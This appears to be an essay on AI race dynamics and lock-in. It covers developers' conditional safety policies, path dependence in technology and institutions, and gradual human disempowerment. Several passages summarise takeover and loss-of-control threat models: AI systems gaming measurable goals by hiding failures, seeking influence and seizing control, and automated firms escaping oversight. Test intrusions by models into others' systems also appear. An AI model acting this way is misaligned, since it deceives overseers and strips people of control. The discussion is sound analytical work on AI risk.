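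The clause has conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The third condition relies on the idea that refusing criminals dangerous help prevents less harm once a rival's model offers it. But this reasoning can greatly weaken safety across an industry, because if every developer promises only to be somewhat safer than the most careless one, that developer largely determines how safe they all are.

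OpenAI's clause says, in effect, that it will be careful as long as others are. That fits an assurance game better than a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would cut its safeguards whatever its rivals did and would have no use for such a clause. The clause could also serve as a threat in a repeated dilemma, since a rival that weakens its safeguards can expect to lose its advantage when OpenAI does the same. Ordinary concern for reputation is the simplest explanation for the promise to announce any change.

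When OpenAI wrote the clause, it had little to lose by keeping its safeguards. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that this pressure has weakened any of them.

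### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

Anthropic's policy is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a promise and named competition as a reason. Its original policy of September 2023 defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This promise did not depend on what anyone else did.

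In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it cannot commit to the second list alone. The company attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the most careless developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

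An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
- **All its competitors have strong safety measures.** It will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost.** It will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

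The promises to delay apply only to models so advanced that they could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The appendix also leaves out the case that worries people most, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless.

The second commitment describes almost exactly how a player in an assurance game should behave. Anthropic says it would hold back if it were confident that everyone else was doing so, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of them. But the condition is demanding, because it covers every competitor with such a model. Suppose there are four, and each is 90% likely to have strong safety measures, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is only about 66%. Anthropic also requires "strong evidence" of this, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The first commitment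 resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can give up some of a large lead to improve safety.

It is unclear how much of the change competition caused. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the post announcing it. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build some safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND has said will probably require help from the national security community. A company with no competitors would also face the first and third of these problems.

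An Anthropic executive was blunter in a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Such statements deserve some scepticism, since a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has a reason to blame its rivals. They are still more informative than the same remark from an outside critic, because Anthropic had advertised the promise and could expect embarrassment for breaking it.

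Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. So the revision weakened a promise about the future rather than removing a safeguard already in use. In April 2026 the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which is still a much weaker commitment than the original promise. According to the change log in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, this addition was mostly a clarification.

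Companies can loosen safety rules for reasons other than competition. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full safety evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it first applied a stricter safeguards standard, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend much on such people. That may well be true, but the narrower standard was also easier to meet in time, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more.

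### The case that safety pays

The most serious objection to the idea of a race to the bottom is that customers and regulators reward safety. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system doesn't want one that leaks records or exceeds its instructions. A company known for such failures may lose sales, pay damages and face investigations. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, a loss of reputation worth more than 20 would have the same effect as a fine. Both firms would then be careful without any agreement, and competition for customers would make AI safer.

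Companies have adopted expensive safeguards without waiting for others. In May 2025 Anthropic began using filters and security measures meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it did this alone and at reasonable cost. It also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would copy one another's precautions, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own first policy. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, although most of this work was still voluntary.

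Imitation is hard to prove, however. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and governments held their first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, that November, so other companies may have been responding to the governments instead. Laws in California, New York and the EU have since begun to require documents of this kind, which rewards companies that already had them. Publishing a framework also doesn't necessarily make a product safer, since the clauses about competitors are themselves parts of frameworks.

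Customer pressure is also limited because customers reward safety that they can see and that protects them. A bank will notice if an AI agent corrupts its accounts, but it gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, and may resent the filter if it sometimes blocks harmless questions. That kind of safety depends on regulators, and Anthropic complained in February 2026 that governments had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Both sides may therefore be right, since competition could improve protection against failures that hurt the buyer while weakening protection against disasters that hurt everybody else.

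### The pauses of 2026

Semafor reports that in early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. But between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without waiting for a law or an agreement, and OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Neither company would have done this in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

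The pauses don't show that the companies were in an assurance game, though. Some of the pauses followed the test intrusions, in which models broke into other organizations' systems. The victims of an intrusion are easy to identify, and they can sue, complain to regulators and talk to journalists. Concern for liability and reputation is enough to explain why a company would then stop to repair its safeguards, even if its rivals carried on. Both companies also had similar problems at about the same time, which could explain without any mutual trust why they paused within a few months of each other.

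How much a developer gives up also matters. A developer that is six months ahead can stop for two weeks and still be ahead, so a short pause is weak evidence of how it would behave in a close race. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence, because the company gives up sales and lets competitors catch up. But if the company expects the model to misbehave when customers use it, holding it back may be the most profitable choice as well as the safest. The best evidence of restraint would be a developer keeping a profitable model off the market to protect outsiders while a rival was selling a similar one.

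Public appeals for a slower pace are weaker evidence than pauses. In 2026 these included a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to which rivals replied. A sincere appeal would count against Deadlock, but it doesn't show whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because players in both would like everyone to slow down together. An appeal may also be self-interested, since a general slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. A rival's reply is easy to make, and so is weak evidence, unless it contains a commitment that others can check.

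The White House accord of September 2026 was voluntary. A voluntary accord could work in an assurance game if the companies can check on one another, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by signing and then racing anyway. If reputation and liability already make a company careful, it will follow most of the accord's terms without signing, so its compliance would be little evidence of whether the accord could restrain a company with more to gain from speed.

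## Path dependence and lock-in

An agreement that ended the AI race would not undo the choices that companies, customers and governments had already made. Economists have argued for forty years about how often early choices become hard to reverse, mostly in the cases of typewriters and video recorders. The question matters for AI because mistakes are much more serious when society cannot reverse them.

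### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not the best available. His earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), introduces the idea with an island where cars have just arrived and there is no rule of the road. Drivers don't care which side they use as long as others use the same one. A dog running into the road at the right moment may decide which side gets ahead, and once that side is far enough ahead, everyone chooses it.

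In the model itself, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a single choice and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience. Suppose a user values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. With a and b for the numbers who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are:

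| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| **User who prefers A** | 10 + 0.5a | 8 + 0.5b |
| **User who prefers B** | 8 + 0.5a | 10 + 0.5b |

A user who prefers A will choose B only if 8 + 0.5b is greater than 10 + 0.5a, so B must lead by more than four adopters. Once either A or B leads by five, everybody chooses it, and its lead can only grow.

Until one technology is five users ahead, each new user is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Reaching a five-user lead takes 25 users on average, and at the start each technology has an even chance of getting there first. If the first three users all happen to prefer A, its chance of taking the market rises to 80%.

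If each earlier adopter instead reduced a technology's value to later adopters by 0.5, the market would return to an even split whatever happened at the start, because even people who preferred A would choose B whenever A got more than four ahead. Hydroelectric power works roughly like this, since the best dam sites are used first.

With increasing returns, an observer who knows everybody's preferences still can't predict the winner. Small subsidies also stop working as one option's lead grows. A subsidy of just over 0.5 is enough to bring people who prefer B back to it when A leads by five, but it takes more than 10.5 when A leads by 25.

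The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all users are alike, and technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while technology B is worth 8 and gains 0.5. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone after. The 101st user gets 20 from A, but would have got 58 from B if the first 100 had chosen it. None of them made a mistake, because the first person to choose B would have received only 8.

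These results depend on returns that keep increasing. If earlier adopters could add at most 1.5 to a technology's value, that gain could never outweigh a difference of 2 in people's own preferences, and both technologies would survive. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, so the losing technology has no owner who might defend it.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard layout. The economist Paul David told its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

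The Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and he spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the problem. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout. It moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER from that row alone.

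By the early 1880s, only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States, and engineers had found ways to build typewriters without typebars. Some of these machines had a keyboard called "Ideal", whose home row contained ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s, when the technical reason for QWERTY was disappearing, the industry was rapidly adopting it as the standard.

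David explained this by the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which its teachers based on Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then produced the lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness:** a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout.
- **Economies of scale:** the more machines had QWERTY, the more reason typists had to learn it, and the more typists knew it, the cheaper it was for an employer to use.
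- **Near-irreversible investment:** typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could cheaply rearrange the keys.

Manufacturers therefore adapted the machines to typists' habits. Expectations probably helped too, since people who thought QWERTY would become the standard had a reason to choose it.

David considered QWERTY the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey in 1932, paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. But he wrote that one story could not establish how much of the economy works this way.

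### Three degrees of path dependence

Ten years later, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that economists were using one term for three different claims. They illustrated the difference with two formats for home video recorders, VHS and Beta, of which VHS took the market:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but does no harm. This would be so if the two formats were equally good and VHS won by luck.
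- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. An example would be if Beta had later proved capable of improvements that early buyers could not foresee.
- **Third degree:** the choice is worse, people knew or could have known it, and some feasible arrangement would have led to the better outcome. An example would be if most buyers had preferred Beta all along but each believed that the others wanted VHS.

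In Liebowitz and Margolis's classification, only third-degree path dependence, the strongest of the three forms, is a remediable error. If the losses from switching would exceed the gains, they say, staying put is not a mistake. They argue that economists have relied on the plausibility of the two weaker claims, which are true of nearly everything durable, to support the strongest one. They also deny that VHS was inferior to Betamax.

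They add that a large loss gives somebody a reason to prevent it. In the example where everyone chose A, an owner of B could have paid the first user 2, the second 1.5, the third 1 and the fourth 0.5. These payments, about 5 in total, would have made B as attractive as A, and B's owner could then have taken the market.

David's claim about the Navy typists implies a third-degree error, since an employer who could recover the cost of retraining in ten days was losing money by not doing it. David's explanation was that retrained typists could take their new skill to another employer. But Liebowitz and Margolis called the evidence in the QWERTY case highly problematic in a 1990 paper. David himself mentioned that the Apple IIc computer had a switch that changed the keyboard to Dvorak's layout. Typists with such a computer don't need a special machine, yet few have changed. Either the benefit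 is smaller than the Navy reported, or people strongly dislike weeks of slow typing.

Other work also favours the critics. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that the layout was about as good a solution to typewriter jamming as its designers could have achieved in 1873. This explains the layout's origin better than its survival, since jamming later stopped being a problem. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post defending the keyboard, cites an experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that this kind of lock-in is possible in theory but rarely a danger in real markets. But an experimental market is a weak test, because nobody in it has spent years learning a trade or closed the schools that teach it.

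The critics are persuasive about consumer products, where the people who lose from a bad standard are mostly the ones who choose it. The hospital case differs because the patients harmed by the dismissal of the nurses had no way to pay the hospitals to avoid it. The dismissal was arguably a third-degree error, since a long test would have revealed the errors on rare illnesses and a rule requiring one was feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that missing markets and coordination failures can cause such errors, but they warn that governments may be unable to correct what private action cannot.

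### How lock-in differs from a collective action problem

A path-dependent process has several stable outcomes, and which one it reaches depends on its history. For example, traffic on two islands with identical cars and drivers can end up on opposite sides of the road. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, ends badly regardless of history. Two firms choosing between careful and fast work will both choose fast, even if both have long records of careful work.

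Assurance games are path-dependent in this sense because they have two equilibria, so a temporary remedy can have a permanent effect if it moves the players to the better one. In the earlier tables of careful and fast firms, a fine of 25 for being fast makes both firms careful in either game. If the government removes the fine a year later, the firms in the prisoner's dilemma go back to being fast, because each can earn 70 instead of 60. The firms in the assurance game stay careful, because a firm that switched to being fast while its rival stayed careful would earn only 50.

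A race can combine the two problems by determining early choices. Suppose A and B in Arthur's model are two medical tools, and A's maker tests for three months while B's tests for twelve. If five hospitals need a tool before B is ready, they will all choose A. Every later hospital will then choose A too, including the half that would have preferred B. A law that requires long tests from then on would end the race, but the hospitals would keep using A.

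Lock-in also gives developers a stronger reason to race, because a company that expects to keep its early customers for years has more to gain from being first. If customers can leave easily, the advantage of a rushed release lasts only until a better product appears. How often customers switch is therefore evidence of how strong the pressure to race is.

### Institutions and the cost of waiting

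Organizations and laws can be harder to change than machines. An organization needs information channels and codes to function, and David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared these to durable equipment. A hospital's appointment codes, for example, are useful because every department knows them, and nobody can replace them in just one department. Institutions also rest on shared expectations that let people coordinate without central direction.

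The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the theory of increasing returns to politics in 2000. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites Pierson's work for the point that lock-in often comes less from technical superiority than from coordination, sunk costs, organizational routines and governance. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on competition from better products to correct lock-in, but competition is weaker in politics. A company can profit by offering a better video recorder, but nobody can set up a rival legal system and attract customers to it. People who benefit from an existing rule will also defend it, and legislatures often deliberately make important rules hard to repeal.

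These difficulties lead to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control while it is new, but nobody knows yet what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that controlling it has become slow and expensive. Schön and colleagues describe something similar in AI, where they think rapid adoption and late regulation let society become deeply dependent on the technology before anybody has dealt with the risks.

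Despite the dilemma, governments should sometimes wait. Suppose a rule that makes hospitals keep enough human checkers costs 10 now, while rebuilding the profession later would cost 100. If there is a 20% chance that the checkers will be needed, waiting has an expected cost of 20, so the rule is worth having even though it will probably prove unnecessary. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost of waiting is only 5, so waiting is better.

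Keeping the decision reversible may be cheaper still. If spending 3 on a small reserve of nurses and one training course reduced the later cost from 100 to 30, the expected cost at a 20% chance would be 3 + 6 = 9, slightly less than the cost of the full rule. These figures leave out the patients harmed before anyone notices the problem, who are a further reason not to wait. Liebowitz and Margolis may be right that nobody can be blamed for a second-degree error, but people can still insure against one.

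### Choosing an AI supplier

A company that builds its work around one supplier's AI model may find it costly to leave, because it would have to rewrite and retest its instructions for the model, reconnect its databases and retrain its staff. The supplier may also improve its product by studying how customers use it, which would be a source of increasing returns. *W. Brian Arthur*, a Santa Fe Institute page about his work, cites Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo as examples of markets where a company may have come to dominate partly by chance.

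The comparison with Facebook is weak in one important respect, since people join a social network because their friends are on it, but a chatbot answers questions just as well if their friends use a different one. Many AI models also accept ordinary language, so a customer can often give a new model much the same instructions as the old one. No one owns the competing technologies in Arthur's model, but AI suppliers own their products, so a supplier that falls behind can cut its prices or help customers switch to it.

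Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in 2026 that the lead among frontier models often changes hands. This is good evidence against the idea that whoever got ahead first would stay ahead. In Arthur's model, a lead of five is permanent, but AI developers have evidently been able to catch up with one another. However, only a few companies can afford to try.

But a supplier can lose its lead in capability and still keep its customers. A hospital, for example, might keep an inferior model for years because a new one would need fresh approval. Better evidence of lock-in would be how much business moves when a superior model appears, how long the move takes, and whether suppliers charge existing customers more than new ones. If customers moved within weeks and with little difficulty, there would be hardly any supplier lock-in.

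Lock-in can also occur among competing suppliers if they have all made the same choice, because customers cannot avoid that choice by switching. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models. His examples include the selection of training data and the rules that determine whose instructions a model follows. The idea is plausible, but developers can revise such choices when they train a new model, so an imprint lasts only if it survives many chances to remove it.

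### Relying on AI in place of human checking

Being able to switch easily between AI suppliers does little to preserve human checking. It may even make the loss of human skills more likely, since a hospital that is unhappy with one tool can buy another instead of rehiring nurses. The decision to stop employing and training people who can do the work themselves is hard to reverse, even when the choice of supplier is not.

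Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to this problem. The choice is between delegating work to AI with little scrutiny and checking what it produces. If n people delegate, the payoff from delegating is

U = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is what a person gains from each other person who works in the same way. In Arthur's model a technology improves as people adopt it. Here quality eventually falls, because errors spread undetected and people lose the ability to judge the results.

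An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce lock-in. Consider a profession of 100 people:

- **Delegating** takes an effort of 1. The quality of the work is 9 when hardly anyone delegates and falls by 0.05 with each person who does.
- **Checking** takes an effort of 2 and always gives a quality of 9.5.
- **Working in the same way as others** adds 0.05 for each person who does so, for both groups. This could be because colleagues share tools and expect work at the same speed.

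The payoff from delegating is then 9 whatever the others do, because as more people delegate, the fall in quality cancels the gain from working the same way as others. The payoff from checking is 9.5/2 + 0.05(100 − n), or 9.75 − 0.05n. If everybody checks, each person gets about 9.75 and nobody wants to change. Once more than 15 people delegate, the payoff from checking falls below 9 and the others start delegating too. Eventually all 100 delegate, each gets 9, and the quality of the work has fallen to 4. Everyone would be better off if all went back to checking, but one person who did so alone would get less than 5.

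Hila calls this kind of result "delegation lock-in". Careful people start to delegate because they can't keep up with colleagues who already do. The paper describes the wider outcome as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a person does best by delegating while others check. But the numbers above produce an assurance game, in which a person whose colleagues all check does best by checking too. If the assurance game is closer to the truth, a profession that still checks most of its work could keep doing so without permanent penalties, but one that has passed the tipping point would need everyone to change together.

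Easier checking would also help. If a tool reduced the effort of checking from 2 to 1.25 by showing its sources, the tipping point would rise from 15 people to 72. Hila recommends disclosing sources in this way, but notes that AI companies may earn more from answers that merely sound trustworthy.

The model is purely theoretical, and its parts do not fully agree. Under the formal condition, quality falls with every additional person who delegates, but in the text it may rise at first and fall only after a threshold. Hila also describes two better outcomes, one in which a lasting minority of people who care about accuracy or understanding keep checking, and another in which employers and institutions impose standards for evidence. Nobody has yet measured whether any profession has a tipping point, or where it lies. Studies of how well professionals work when their AI tools are unavailable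 would help, as would figures on how many people are still training to do the work without them.

### Infrastructure and rules

The slowest choices to reverse may be the physical and legal ones. Schön and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could become environmentally harmful and hard to change:

- **Infrastructure:** data centers and their supply chains are expensive and last a long time, so their owners have a strong reason to keep using them.
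- **Ideas and institutions:** once large models trained on huge amounts of data become the norm, industry standards, university courses and research priorities follow, and less wasteful methods get less attention.
- **Governance:** rules that cover only the direct environmental effects of AI give companies little reason to develop fundamentally different systems.

An oil and gas industry expert told researchers that AI could keep fossil fuel companies competitive for longer, as fracking had done by giving them access to new reserves. An interviewee had also seen the first data centers seeking direct gas connections. Gas companies and data centers could come to depend on each other, as the companies use AI to find and sell fuel and data centers become some of their major customers.

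The assessment by Schön and colleagues lists plausible mechanisms but does not measure them. It combines a selective literature review with six interviews, two for each of its three case studies, and they say that the interviews are only illustrations. Some of the lock-in may also be first-degree, which is harmless. A data center that runs for twenty years is not a mistake if its builders took its costs into account and society is content with the result. The case for a third-degree error is stronger where the builders do not pay for the pollution, but then the externality explains the original mistake, and lock-in explains why it lasts.

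The leading AI model changes often, but this is weak evidence about lock-in to physical infrastructure. A new model can overtake its rivals using the same chips, data centers and gas plant. Competition might even deepen the lock-in, since every developer that wants the lead needs more chips, data centers and power.

Railways show that rules can end confusion but also create lock-in. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge (the distance between the rails) becomes more valuable to a railway as more of the railways it connects with use it. According to Jedlička, Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict between rival gauges. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War sped up the adoption of one standard in place of more than twenty. A common standard was very useful to both countries, even if another gauge would have served as well or better.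 AI rules offer the same benefit but also risk lock-in, since companies will build their products and compliance departments around whatever the first rules require.

Jedlička also gives a reason to doubt that reliance on AI will keep growing. He criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose influence over their institutions, because they include the feedback that makes the process worse but leave out the resistance it would provoke. In 2023, for example, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects the EU, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ so much, which would make a single worldwide lock-in less likely. A country that kept its human checkers would also give other countries a basis for comparison and people who could train new checkers.

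## Whether catastrophe needs a faulty system

A country that has dismissed its human checkers can still decide to train new ones. Some researchers worry that people could gradually lose the power to make such decisions, even if no AI system malfunctioned and nobody misused one. If they are right, making every system do what its operator intends would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The catastrophe mostly at issue here is permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define this as humanity permanently losing both its meaningful influence over civilization's course and any realistic way to restore it. People might still be alive, and even rich. Handing work over to AI does not meet this definition by itself, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.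 Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain why all of these would fail.

### Getting what one can measure

The first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) presents an early version of the worry. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, starts from the fact that trial and error works only for goals that are easy to measure. A campaigner can try many messages to see which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but nobody can learn this way how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her. Christiano expects machine learning to make us much better at achieving easily measured goals than at achieving hard-to-measure ones.

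Institutions would then increasingly get what they measure rather than what they want. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating those who complain. Advisers would convince investors who wanted to improve the world that their investments were doing so. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures, but in time that job would also become too complicated, and they would hand it to systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

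This story supports the claim less than it appears to, because Christiano presents it as what happens if "we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning developers can't get AI systems to try to do what their operators want. If a police chief asks a system for less crime and it reduces complaints instead, the system is faulty. The second part of his post, in which AI systems seek influence and eventually seize control, depends even more clearly on misalignment.

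Suppose a police chief's promotion depends on the number of complaints, and he asks an AI system to reduce that number, knowing it will suppress complaints. The system then does exactly what he intends. The fault lies in how the city judges its police, and better AI would make the problem worse by suppressing complaints more effectively.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to describe how humans could go extinct without any single culprit. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explained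 that roles such as producer and consumer account for these processes better than the choices of particular firms do.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates their managers, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing prefer to trade with one another because they can close deals faster. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their products are cheap, so it is hard to persuade a court that they are doing any harm. By the time people are sure the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The world runs out of farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which people need but the machines do not.

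Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose business to more permissive countries. The ending stays the same because competition keeps eliminating slower producers, whoever they are. Critch concludes that giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside would help, but that reducing the competitive pressure is arguably necessary too.

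Critch and Russell (2023) gave this kind of harm its own category in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI that sorts harms by who is accountable. A harm falls under "diffusion of responsibility" if no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. They put the 2010 flash crash in this category. The other five categories cover technology that has a bigger or worse effect than its creators expected, creators who willfully ignore a harm, and criminals or states that use AI as a weapon.

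One of their stories illustrates the claim better than the production web does. Employers use a free algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested within a year, and reject those who score badly. Some rejected applicants can't find work and start to steal. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the arrests become new data that raise the predicted risk for similar people. The employers and police get the predictions they asked for, and the predictions come true partly because people act on them.

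The production web is a more doubtful example. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, trained to produce profitable business practices. Critics have objected that these systems are simply misaligned. If shareholders were running out of water, a company AI that really served them would warn them and spend the company's money on water instead of continuing to build factories.

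A defender of the story can answer that owners may give up control willingly. Suppose a board meets its automated chief executive every week to check its decisions. Rival boards drop these meetings to close deals faster, so this board does too. The AI warns that it will now make more choices the board would dislike, and the board tells it to go ahead. The AI has followed its instructions throughout, and every board would have preferred that all of them keep the meetings. This convincingly explains how owners might lose oversight, but not why they still wouldn't restore the meetings when their own lives were at stake.

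### Harms that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. As Jedlička summarizes her account, a decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when an AI system suddenly seizes power. In an accumulative one, many less severe harms weaken economic and political systems until they cannot recover. Her main scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. A country might survive a banking crisis if its people trusted the government, or a collapse of trust if its economy was sound, but not both at once.

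This distinction concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, not whether any system was faulty. Cyberattacks are misuse even when they are part of a slow decline, and the war that Steven Byrnes imagined, with no disobedient AI on either side, could be sudden. But examining AI systems individually can miss accumulative risk, because each harm may be too small to show up in a safety test for catastrophes.

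### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the fullest case that humanity could lose control without any sudden jump in AI capabilities and without AI systems conspiring to take power. Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour and consent.
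2. AI could replace both.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people.
4. Institutions that no longer need people respond to them less.
5. People would find it very hard to regain the influence they had lost.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might then die out. They add that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. The conclusion needs all five premises, so refuting any one of them would defeat the argument as it stands.

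### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for human labour gives people more influence than open acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a product, though it is less visible. Most Americans have money to buy things like coffee because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Even history's cruellest governments needed people to grow food and fight, which set some limit on how badly they could treat everyone.

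Institutions also look after people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, but this doesn't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone's labour. Pensioners vote, and they have children who work and who expect to grow old themselves.

Countries that live on oil are a closer comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state that taxes AI instead of workers with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies. But both are monarchies that give their citizens little political say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that a state can keep people comfortable without needing their work, and that people who already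 have political power may be able to keep it. They are therefore better evidence for the fear that people will lose influence than for the fear that they will lose their livelihoods.

### Can AI replace both labour and consent?

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could become better than people at nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few tasks to move to. An AI workforce is also much easier to expand than a human one, since a human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system and pay only for the computing power.

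A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs the consent of the soldiers, police officers and clerks who carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that always did what their operator intended could remove this check by replacing these people, so in this case each system's perfect obedience would add to the danger.

Some writers expect AI to be a normal technology, whose effects will continue to depend on people and institutions. For example, customers may keep preferring human teachers, priests or nurses. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, replies that institutions themselves change in response to new abilities and incentives. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues also doesn't require every job to disappear. People lose their leverage when a strike no longer hurts anyone, and that could happen while many still have work. Kulveit and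 colleagues don't prove that AI will get that far, which remains a forecast.

### Does competition reward replacement?

Firms that check every AI decision will be slower than firms that don't. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that automation can cause damage before it happens, because people expect it. If students believe that AI will soon read referral letters, fewer will train to do it, and hospitals will then need the AI.

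Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-assisted seizures of power, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that aligned AI would help people escape such competition. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers, far cleverer than they are, to warn them if they were about to lose control. Only a few dozen people would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson doesn't see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost their power.

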